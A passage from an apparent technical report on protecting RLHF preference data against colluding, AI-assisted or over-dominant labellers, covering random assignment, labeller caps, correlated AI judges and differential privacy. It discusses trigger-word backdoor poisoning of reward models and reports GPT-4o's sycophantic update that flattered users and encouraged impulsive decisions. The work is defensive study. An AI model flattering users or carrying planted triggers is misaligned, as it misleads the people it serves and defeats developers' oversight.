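| 20 | 10.1% | 30% |

Random assignment protects best against small groups of colluding annotators. It also prevents colluders from picking the items that matter most to them, which is important because the narrowest attacks described earlier needed fewer than 100 well-chosen labels.

### Assigning items and checking identities

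The software should pick the labellers for each item at random and not let anyone browse a list of open tasks. It should also limit skipping, because a labeller who can skip any number of items can keep skipping until one they want appears. Honest labellers need to skip some items, such as those on subjects they know nothing about, so the project could allow a small quota of skips and look into anyone who uses it up.

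Labellers shouldn't see earlier labels, running totals or each other's comments before they submit their own choice. The software should also shuffle the order of the two responses separately for each labeller. Some people lean towards whichever response comes first, and if everyone sees the same order, those people will all lean towards the same response.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the responses, which would make their trigger attack much harder, even for a group. If all 100 labellers write equal numbers of prompts, the five colluders write 5% of them. When the writer also supplies one of the three labels, a colluding writer needs only one other colluder among the remaining two labellers. Random assignment provides one on 8% of the colluders' prompts, or about 130 items in a project of 33,300. If writers never label their own prompts, two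 of the three labellers must be colluders, which happens on only about 6 items.

Separating prompt writing from labelling also helps when each item has only one label. A lone attacker could still write prompts containing a trigger, but someone else would label all of them, and the project wouldn't have to buy extra labels. In a live conversation, there isn't time to wait for a second labeller, but the writer could choose which response continues the conversation, and someone else could later supply the label used in training. This takes a second person's time, but the two people don't have to work simultaneously.

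Neither measure stops colluders who have agreed on a rule in advance. If they all know the trigger word, each of them can pick the agreed response when the word appears, without contacting the others. Random assignment only makes it unlikely that two of them will see the word in the same item.

All these calculations assume that 100 accounts belong to 100 people. One person with five accounts has the same power as five colluders and coordinates more easily. A project can compare payment details, identity documents, devices and network addresses, and treat matching accounts as one labeller. Some matches will be innocent, such as two people in one household, so a cautious first step is to never give linked accounts the same item. One person interviewed for Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* described coordinated human fraud as part of a challenge for online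 surveys that is broader than chatbots.

Recruiting through several vendors makes it harder for one group to dominate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used labellers hired through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. If a project with three vendors takes one label per item from each, colluders from the same vendor cannot form a majority. This protection fails if colluders sign up through different vendors, so the developer needs to check for duplicate identities across all three.

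### What labellers have in common

People who have never met can still make the same mistakes if they have had the same training. On the summarisation project, labellers practised on a shared set of items, and on some of them they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. This process probably made the labels more accurate by the researchers' standard, but it also selected people likely to share the researchers' blind spots.

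The labellers also had a shared chat room where they could discuss difficult comparisons. One confident answer there can influence many labels. Staff could use such a room to answer general questions about the rules, but keep discussion of specific items out of it until everyone assigned to those items has labelled them.

Similar backgrounds can also make labels less independent. Of the 21 summarisation labellers who answered an optional demographic survey, about three quarters were American or Filipino, and none was 60 or older. If most labellers share a view on politics or manners, adding more people like them makes the reward model more confident in that view. Recruiting from more countries and age groups helps only if people from different groups label the same items.

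Agreement rates don't show whether labellers share an error or whether their standards have all gradually changed. To check for gradual change, the summarisation team included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between summaries from a fixed early model and human-written ones. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, which suggests that their standards didn't change much, but this check would not detect an error that was present from the start.

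### Labellers who use AI

Two honest labellers who ask the same chatbot which response is better can act like colluders without knowing of each other. Cox reported for 404 Media in September 2026 that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, a company that hires contractors for this work, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

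Other contractors review the work for signs of AI, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. Reviewers may not use AI-detection tools, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar and translation. They are told to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to tell workers what raised suspicion, since that would help people hide their use of AI. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they look like AI. One contractor said the answer is usually yes. Reviewers who ask there before deciding are no longer judging independently.

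Most of these signs appear in written comments, but a preference label is a single choice and has no style. A developer could run popular chatbots on the same items and look for labellers whose choices match one chatbot's far more often than their colleagues' do, though a good labeller and a good chatbot will often agree anyway.

Estimates of AI use vary widely with the task and the platform. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated around 30% for another summarising task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. The AI-assisted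 answers were high-quality but resembled each other.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their records on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. The data covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers used ChatGPT on only 1% of these submissions, although 68% of the workers used it on at least one. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

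About half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, so the problem extends beyond writing. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI. The histories didn't cover the other AI services that most of these workers also used. AI use was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate could be higher among people who compare long technical responses for a living.

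By the earlier voting formula, a chatbot that supplies 1% of all labels will supply at least two of the three labels on about 0.03% of randomly assigned items. If it supplies 30% of all labels, it will do so on 22% of items. A project with one label per item doesn't have the protection of voting, so each chatbot answer goes straight into the training data under a person's name.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Nearly a third of those 44 said one sign was strong similarity between different workers' answers, which shows that the answers were no longer independent.

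In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, Mechanical Turk workers reported using AI much more often than workers on Prolific or Clickworker did. A developer who adds a vendor to protect against collusion should therefore check that the vendor's workers aren't all consulting the same chatbot. Fully automated answers seem to be a smaller problem on most platforms. Retraction Watch describes a study in which 16% of Mechanical Turk data looked automated, probably because of old-fashioned scripts, but nearly all the widely used platforms showed little sign of AI agents.

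### AI models as labellers

A model that labels everything is a single labeller with a 100% share. Anyone who can alter the model or its judging instructions can change every label. Running it several times on each item doesn't help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors in repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At those correlations, five votes are equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax.

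Using different models is better, but they share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

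A model used as a judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. A reward model trained on that judge's labels would learn to reward the same mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between models' errors on preference data by comparing the choices of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with reference labels from RewardBench. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset used in some of the poisoning experiments, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

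Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that chose the better response counts as wrong. Hossain and colleagues deliberately flipped up to 10% of the reference labels for a group of weaker models and found little change. Such mistakes should matter more for judges that make few errors, so 0.56 may be an overestimate.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared nine models from seven families against an unusually good reference, 100 human labels per item. On the main task, judging how one sentence relates to another, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The result also held for a preference task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern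 in forecasting, where the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | Preferences (RewardBench) | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Three leading models | Safety preferences | 0.60 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
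| Five smaller models with two prompts each | Preferences (RewardBench) | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six leading and five smaller models | Preferences (RewardBench) | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven families | Relation between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Nine models from seven families | Preferences (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | Kohli |
| Three models | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 (calculated) | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

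Mixing leading and smaller models gave the most independence, but the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate on RewardBench (91.5%) than the vote of the three leading models (93.3%). A developer might accept that loss to avoid depending on a few similar models.

Human labellers seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. At that correlation, three human labels are worth 2.3 to 2.6 independent ones. The estimate treats labellers as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for collusion or shared training, and nobody has measured this on a large RLHF project.

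High agreement among AI judges is easily mistaken for quality, though shared errors would also produce it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had four models score chatbot answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 to 0.80 between pairs of models, but only 0.32 between individual crowdworkers and the average of the others. The researchers see the models' agreement as encouraging, and the judge they preferred did match the average human score better than individual people did.

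Judges also tend to favour related models. A judge that often prefers its own family may be recognising better answers, so *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared the support each family's answers got from a judge of the same family with the support they got from other judges. In all four families tested, the related judge was more favourable, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges were also unreliable, reversing their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

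*Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Awuni and colleagues did find it in Llama, though more weakly than in the other three families. The size of the bias depends on the models and the method.

A judge can also be related to a model through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on text written by GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama, then had the same three models judge the results. GPT-4o and Gemini each clearly favoured the model trained on its own text, but there was almost no such bias between GPT-4o and Llama. Developers often train on text from other companies' models, so a judge from a different company may still be related to the model it judges.

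A project that uses AI labels should therefore count all labels from one model as coming from one labeller, however many times it runs the model, and be wary of counting closely related models as separate labellers. One reasonable design takes one label from an AI judge and two from people recruited through different vendors. The AI judge then can't decide an item alone, unless one of the people has secretly used the same model.

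### When to discuss and when to label blind

People often judge better after talking with each other. The summarisation researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing them. A critic of blind labelling could reasonably ask why a project should forbid discussion when it removes so much disagreement.

The 95% figure measures agreement, not accuracy. Discussion raises accuracy when one person has noticed something the others missed, such as a false claim or a bug in code. It can also raise agreement because people defer to whoever is most senior or most certain. When people disagree about taste, as they mostly did in the items Zhang and colleagues studied, talking until everyone agrees hides a real difference of opinion.

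Discussion also lets an attacker influence other people's labels. With two honest labellers who are each right 84% of the time, a lone attacker wins 29% of three-label votes. If the attacker argues for the wrong response first and changes one in five of the labels that would have been right, the honest labellers' accuracy drops to 67% and the attacker wins 55% of votes.

Keeping labels independent depends mostly on when labellers discuss items. Before the main work, they can discuss practice items freely, as the summarisation team did with a small group before writing its instructions. During the work, each labeller chooses without seeing the others' choices, and the software stores each choice permanently. Afterwards, labellers can discuss the items they disagreed on, to correct factual errors and find unclear rules. The project should keep the original labels and record the discussed verdict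 separately, as one judgement rather than three.

Discussion after blind labelling is most worthwhile on test items and on questions with a checkable answer, where a single correct verdict matters more than the spread of opinion. *OSReward* used this order for its test set. For ordinary preferences, blind labels are usually enough, and discussion is more useful for improving the instructions for the next batch.

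## Limiting each labeller's share

Blind labelling and random assignment make it harder for labellers to work together, but a person who supplies 10% of the labels can distort the reward signal alone, because on most projects nobody else labels the same items. A cap on each labeller's share is meant to keep anyone from supplying that many.

### How a few people come to do most of the labelling

Many crowdsourcing platforms pay by the task and let people take as many tasks as they like, so fast workers with time to spare do most of the work. For Anthropic's 2022 dataset, Bai and colleagues recruited workers from Mechanical Turk and from Upwork, where it is easier to pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it.

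Developers often add to the imbalance by going back to people they trust. Bai and colleagues checked only their most prolific workers, then kept working with the ones whose conversations they liked. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) describes a similar habit across language research, where teams recruit a few good workers and have each produce a very large number of examples.

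Shares can also become unequal without piecework. In the project described in *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI paid contractors by the hour to help train a model that answered questions by searching the web, and five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data. OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, relied on more than 13,500 volunteers, awarding points for completed tasks and ranking people on leaderboards, but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues warn in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) that this probably over-represents those users' values and interests.

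The table compares an equal share with what the busiest people supplied. The first three datasets come from Geva and colleagues, and in these people wrote questions or sentences instead of choosing between responses. Community Alignment is a preference dataset from Meta, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| Dataset | People | Equal share | Supplied by the busiest |
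|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 0.8% | Top person 17%, top five 70% |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 1.2% | Top person 24%, top five 53% |
| MNLI | 380 | 0.3% | Top person 10%, top five 22% |
| WebGPT | 56 | 1.8% | Top five about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | not given | – | About 20 people 80% |
| InstructGPT | about 40 | 2.5% | not given |
| MultiPref | 189 or 227, depending on the paper | about 0.5% | not given |
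| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 0.03% | One person had 249 conversations |

InstructGPT had about 40 labellers, so even an equal split would have given each of them about 2.5% of the labels. A 2% cap would have required at least 50 labellers, about ten more than Ouyang and colleagues hired.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, collected eight other datasets that record who gave each label. Five of them had more than 50 annotators, and in four of those five a small group gave most of the labels. In the fifth, a sentiment dataset, 1,481 people each labelled a similar number of examples. So a large pool can share the work evenly, but its size doesn't guarantee that it will.

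### Do models learn the labeller?

It matters less if one labeller provides a large share of the data when that person's habits average out during training. Geva and colleagues tested whether they do, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. They first gave the model each annotator's ID along with the example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that increase could be due to chance.

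A model can sometimes identify annotators from their writing, without needing their IDs. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive annotators from their text. On CommonsenseQA, it achieved F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.76 to 0.91. On MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly, the scores were below 0.5.

They then held out the examples of five people who had written few, trained the model on everyone else's, and compared its accuracy on the held-out examples with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups tested this way, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets, it was lower in about half the tests, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

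To test whether some annotators simply write harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of a top annotator's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points. A few examples from the same author wouldn't make hard questions so much easier, so the model had probably not learned that person's style before.

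Preference labellers usually choose between texts that a model wrote, which leaves less room for personal style. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by unseen labellers and 72.4% of choices by labellers they had trained on. This 2.8-point gap is small compared with Geva and colleagues' worst results.

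This result is somewhat reassuring about labellers' honest quirks. But the unseen labellers had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test couldn't reveal a bias that everyone shared. It also measured average accuracy, which barely changes when a labeller skews the reward on one narrow topic.

The gap could be wider where labellers write their own prompts, as on Anthropic's project. A reward model might then learn to associate certain prompt styles with certain tastes. Deng and colleagues' results show that information about the annotator can improve predictions. When they gave models a trainable representation of each annotator, accuracy on a dataset of emotions in online comments rose from 63% to 70% for one model. Adding just the annotator's ID to the text made predictions worse in their tests, unlike in Geva and colleagues' experiments, so a model may need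 some help to use this information.

### The effective number of labellers

A count of labellers says little if most of them did almost nothing. A better measure uses each person's share of the labels, sᵢ:

effective number of labellers = 1 / Σ sᵢ².

Dividing 1 by the sum of the labellers' squared shares gives N if N people have equal shares, and a number close to 1 if one person does nearly everything. Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration.

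Suppose each labeller has a bias bᵢ, for example towards long answers, and these biases are independent with variance v. The average bias in the dataset is Σ sᵢbᵢ, where sᵢ is each labeller's share, and its variance is v Σ sᵢ². This equals v divided by the effective number of labellers, so 100 labellers with unequal shares and an effective number of 31 dilute personal biases only as well as 31 labellers with equal shares. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all labellers have in common.

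Even if everyone outside the top five had done equal work, CommonsenseQA's 132 writers would count as only 10 equal contributors, OpenBookQA's 84 as 12, WebGPT's 56 contractors as 18 and MNLI's 380 writers as 67. Anthropic's early data can't have had an effective number of contributors above about 31, however many people supplied the remaining 20%.

The hypothetical project with 100 labellers and 100,000 labels had the same pattern. Twenty labellers supplied 4% each and the other 80 supplied 0.25% each, so the sum of squares is 20 × 0.04² + 80 × 0.0025² = 0.0325, and the effective number is 31. Under a 2% cap, the busiest 20 give up half of their work and the other 80 go from 250 labels each to 750, which raises the effective number to 80. The next table shows other caps. Its last column shows how many of the busiest labellers would have to collude to supply 5% of the labels.

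| Cap | Labels moved away from the busiest 20 | Effective number of labellers | Colluders needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| 3% | 20,000 | 50 | 2 |
| 2% | 40,000 | 80 | 3 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.5%, with 100 more people | 70,000 | 200 | 10 |

The 2% cap reduces the typical size of the average personal bias by 38%, which is worthwhile. It does much less against a group of attackers. To reach a share t of the labels under a cap c, a group needs at least t/c people, and the 2% cap raises that minimum only from two to three. One person with three accounts can also reach the same share, so the cap's protection depends on the project's identity checks.

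### Where a cap has to apply

A cap on each labeller's share of the whole dataset can still leave one person in control of part of it. In the project above, a 2% cap allows each labeller 2,000 labels. If only 4,000 labels concern some topic, such as drug doses, one labeller could supply half of them within the cap. The narrow attacks described earlier needed far fewer than 2,000 labels.

Random assignment prevents most of this. A labeller who receives a random 2% of all items will get about 80 of the 4,000 on drug doses, and very rarely more than 110. A separate cap for each topic matters most where people choose their tasks, write their own prompts or qualify for specialist work. Topic caps also require a list of topics, which won't include one defined by a private trigger word, so they can't replace having a second person label the prompts.

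Each labeller's share of a single batch needs a limit too. In the last phase of Anthropic's project, the team retrained its models roughly every week and used the new ones to write the next responses for workers to compare. This phase produced 22,000 of the project's roughly 162,000 comparisons in about five weeks, or about 4,400 a week. A cap of 2% of the total would allow each worker 3,240 labels, nearly three quarters of one week's batch. Few people could label that many in a week, but a busy worker could easily supply 10% or 20% of a batch and so influence which responses everyone else sees the following week.

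A percentage cap also lets each labeller cast more votes as the dataset grows. A 2% cap would have limited the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment to 40 of the 2,000 votes, instead of 200, but it would permit 20,000 in a dataset of a million. In their experiments, the number of poisoned votes mattered more than the share, and they cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues with a similar finding about poisoned training text. A project that expects to grow should therefore also set a maximum number of labels per person, at least for each topic.

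The cap should count labels the same way the training does. InstructGPT's loss function gave each ranking equal weight, however many pairwise labels it contained, so a cap on that project should have counted rankings. If the training gives extra weight to some labels, such as strong preferences, the cap should limit each labeller's share of the total weight.

A single vendor or other source of feedback can also supply too much of the data. WebGPT got about 75% of its data from 46 contractors at one company, Surge AI, and 25% from ten on Upwork. A bad instruction at Surge AI, or a chatbot popular with its contractors, could have affected three quarters of the data, even if each contractor there had a small share.

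In April 2025, OpenAI had trouble with the weight of an entire source of feedback when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

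A small change in weight can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 4 on the user signal. With a weight of 0.2 on the user signal, flattery changes the total reward by −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so training discourages it. With a weight of 0.3, the change is −1 + 1.2 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

A cap on each user's share would not have helped, because no user cast more than a tiny fraction of the votes. Only a limit on the combined weight of user votes could have helped. OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted user votes against other sources. It called its explanation an early assessment, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users also looked good, although some expert testers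 felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### Quotas, discarding and down-weighting

A developer can enforce a cap before or after collecting the labels. Under a work quota, a person gets no new items once they reach the limit. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents should handle private information, used a very strict quota of six samples per person. The final data came from 599 people in more than 20 countries, so nobody supplied much over 0.17% of it.

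The alternative is to let people work freely and correct the imbalance later. Discarding the excess labels is simple but wasteful, because each discarded label also shrinks the total on which the cap is based. In the hypothetical project, the busiest 20 people have 4,000 labels each and everyone else has 20,000 altogether. Cutting the 20 to 2,000 labels each leaves 60,000 in total, so each of them still supplies 3.3%. To get each share down to 2%, the developer has to keep only 667 labels from each of them, which leaves about 33,300, a third of the original data.

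Down-weighting keeps all the labels but gives those from the busiest 20 labellers a weight of one sixth, so each labeller's share of the training weight is the same as after discarding. By the standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)² / Σw², the data is equivalent to 50,000 equally weighted labels. This is more than the 33,333 left after discarding, but half the number the developer paid for.

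| Method | Labels kept | Worth in equally weighted labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work quota | 100,000 | 100,000 | Finding people to give 40,000 more labels |
| Discarding | 33,333 | 33,333 | Two thirds of the labels wasted |
| Down-weighting | 100,000 | 50,000 | Half of the information lost |

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) weighted annotators equally in an analysis rather than in training. The paper summarised 44 cases twice, first weighting each case equally and then each annotator equally, so that prolific annotators wouldn't dominate. The two averages differed by less than one point in every category. Equal weighting changes little when busy and occasional labellers behave alike, as they apparently did here. It still loses some information, but it protects the developer if the two groups behave differently.

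Quotas look best in the table, but they require more labellers, and each new one must be paid before labelling anything useful. WebGPT gave contractors a paid trial of a few hours and asked every labeller to complete about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also done. At ten minutes each, those comparisons take about 17 hours. They add 5% to the work of a labeller who goes on to make 2,000 comparisons, but double the work of one limited to 100.

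Low quotas also make it hard to judge individual labellers. Detecting a labeller who poisons an eighth of their work takes hundreds of shared items, and six are too few to judge anyone. *ResponseRank* compares labels from the same person, so when it needed a smaller version of MultiPref, it kept or dropped whole annotators. Picking comparisons at random could have left some people with a single comparison. A strict quota likewise leaves little data on each person. It also brings in many strangers, which helps an attacker who can open new accounts.

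A moderate cap therefore seems better than the lowest possible one. With 100 regular labellers, a limit of 1% or 2% would spread the work widely and still leave 1,000 to 2,000 labels for checking each person's work.

Specialist topics may have too few qualified labellers to meet even that limit. If only eight doctors label medical items, at least one of them must supply 12.5% or more of the labels. The developer can recruit more doctors, leave some items unlabelled, or accept the high share and add a second label to those items. Another doctor could provide the second label or, as in MultiPref, a crowdworker could. A crowdworker may miss a subtle medical error but can still notice if every answer praises one company's drug. Discarding a doctor's labels to meet a general 2% cap would be a poor choice because it removes the most expensive labels where they are scarcest.

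### A formal limit on one person's influence

A share cap limits how many labels a person supplies but does not guarantee a limit on their effect. Differential privacy provides that guarantee mathematically. Researchers developed it to stop a published result from revealing anyone's data, and it works by ensuring that no one person's data can change the result much. This also limits how much an attacker can change the result by supplying false data.

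The version that fits labellers covers all of one person's labels together. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) define it in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's labels, let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let O be any set of possible outcomes. The procedure satisfies the guarantee if

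Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure (0.00001 in the experiments). For poisoning, O can be the set of models with a certain backdoor. If the backdoor has a 0.1% chance of appearing when the person labels honestly, the formula limits how likely it is to appear when they don't.

| ε | Multiplier e^ε | Highest chance with one attacker | Highest chance with two colluders |
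|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no limit | no limit |

The guarantee weakens quickly when labellers collude, because each additional colluder multiplies the limit by another factor of e^ε. It also covers only labels. Prompts count as public information, so the formula doesn't restrict what an attacker can achieve by writing them.

One simple way to satisfy the definition is to flip labels at random, so that nobody can tell what a person chose. This works well when each person gives one label, because ε = 3 then requires flipping only 4.7% of labels. But if a person gives m labels, ε has to be divided among them, and the proportion to flip rises to 1 / (1 + e^(ε/m)). With 50 labels per person, even ε = 8 means flipping 46% of all labels, which leaves 8% of the signal. Measuring preferences with the same precision would then take more than 150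 times as many labels as without flipping.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues designed a better method. At each training step, it takes a random group of labellers and averages the changes that each labeller's labels would make to the model, so each labeller counts equally, however many labels they gave. It then checks whether most labellers' averages are close together, and stops training if they aren't. It drops any average that is close to fewer than half of the others, keeps any that is close to at least two thirds, and decides at random in between. Finally, it averages the remaining values and adds random noise. Because those values are similar, a modest amount of noise hides any one of them.

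They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 people giving 50 labels each. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the model before this training. At ε = 3, a 2-billion-parameter model won 39% of comparisons, so the training had made it worse. The rival methods also stayed below 50%. At ε = 8, the new method won 63%. Training therefore helped only at a setting where the formal limit is too loose to rule anything out, even though each person supplied only 0.06% of the labels. The limit describes the worst case, and a real attacker would probably achieve far less, but nobody tested the method against one.

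Dropping outlying labellers would remove a clumsy saboteur, but it would also remove an honest labeller with unusual views. A careful attacker who poisons an eighth of their labels might stay close enough to the other labellers to avoid removal.

Spreading the labels across more people also reduces the damage that a given level of protection does to training. In the experiments, with the total number of labels fixed and ε at 3, the effective noise was 0.139 when each person gave 5 labels and 0.461 when each gave 50.

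Larger models have so far had a weaker form of protection. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and report little loss of quality. Reversing a preference label in DPO changes the gradient only along one direction, which depends on the prompt and the two responses, so their method adds randomness only along that direction. But the guarantee covers one label at a time, and they leave protection for all of a person's labels to future work. For someone with 2,000 labels, ε would be multiplied by 2,000, leaving effectively no limit on that person's influence.

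Kleine Buening and colleagues limit each labeller's influence without adding noise. They estimate a separate reward function for each labeller and take the median of each parameter. If four labellers' estimates for a parameter are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a fifth labeller exaggerates to push theirs to 50, the median is 0.6, while the average would be 10.4. As with the averaging in Zhang, Lei and colleagues' method, each labeller counts once, however many labels they give.

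### What laboratories publish

No major AI laboratory appears to publish a numeric cap on how much of its preference data one labeller can supply. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed three years of public documents about OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents mostly described what labellers had to do and gave few details on how the companies selected and trained them. Recent documents often left out how the companies collected human feedback.

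The closest published rule to a limit on each labeller's share is InstructGPT's limit on prompts from each customer. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from people using OpenAI's models and accepted at most 200 from each user ID, about 0.6% of the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set. This makes it harder for a customer to fill the data with one kind of prompt, but it doesn't restrict the labellers who judged the responses.

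Laboratories may have internal limits that they don't disclose. If the work on the largest OpenAI projects that Cox reported on were divided equally, each contractor's share would be below 0.01%. But the number of contractors doesn't show whether a few dozen of them do most of the work. A laboratory could show this without identifying anyone by publishing the largest individual share and the effective number of labellers for each dataset.

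## Combining the labels into a training signal

When several people label an item, the developer has to turn their choices into something a reward model can learn from. Suppose five people compare answers A and B, and four choose A while one chooses B. The developer doesn't know whether the dissenter is hostile, made a mistake, or noticed something the others missed.

### Four ways to treat a dissenter

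The developer could take the majority's choice and discard the fifth label, keep all five labels as separate training examples, or record the split in a single example, called a *soft target*. The developer could also weight each label by how reliable its labeller seems to be.

With a soft target of 80% for a, the loss becomes

L = −0.8 log σ(Δ) − 0.2 log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the score lead of a over b. Its slope is σ(Δ) − 0.8, so training pushes the lead towards log(4), or about 1.39, where the model gives a an 80% chance.

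| Treatment | Target for a | Score lead at that target | Weight of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | No limit | 1 |
| Every label kept | 80% | 1.39 | 5 |
| Soft target | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| Reliability weighting: everyone 80% reliable | 98.5% | 4.16 | 1 |
| Reliability weighting: dissenter 95% reliable, the others 60% | 21% | −1.32 | 1 |

When one of five labellers disagrees with the other four, a majority vote always discards the dissenting label, while a soft target always gives it a fifth of the weight. Keeping every label as a separate training example trains the reward model toward the same gap between the two responses' scores as the soft target does, but an item with five labels then counts five times as much as an item with one. Of these methods, only reliability weighting can favour the dissenter's label, and it does so when the dissenter's track record is much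 better than the others'.

In the experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues got slightly more accurate reward models when they trained on majority labels than when they kept every label. The results of their model that predicts a mean and a spread depend on how it is trained. An older version ignored ties, treated slight and strong preferences alike and assumed that the two responses' scores were independent. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 53.3%, compared with 66.4% for the newer version.

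### Estimating who is reliable

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating reliability in 1979. It needs no trusted answers, because it alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how accurate each labeller is:

1. Treat the majority's choice as the right answer on every item.
2. For each labeller, work out how often they give each answer when a is right and when b is right.
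3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers settle.

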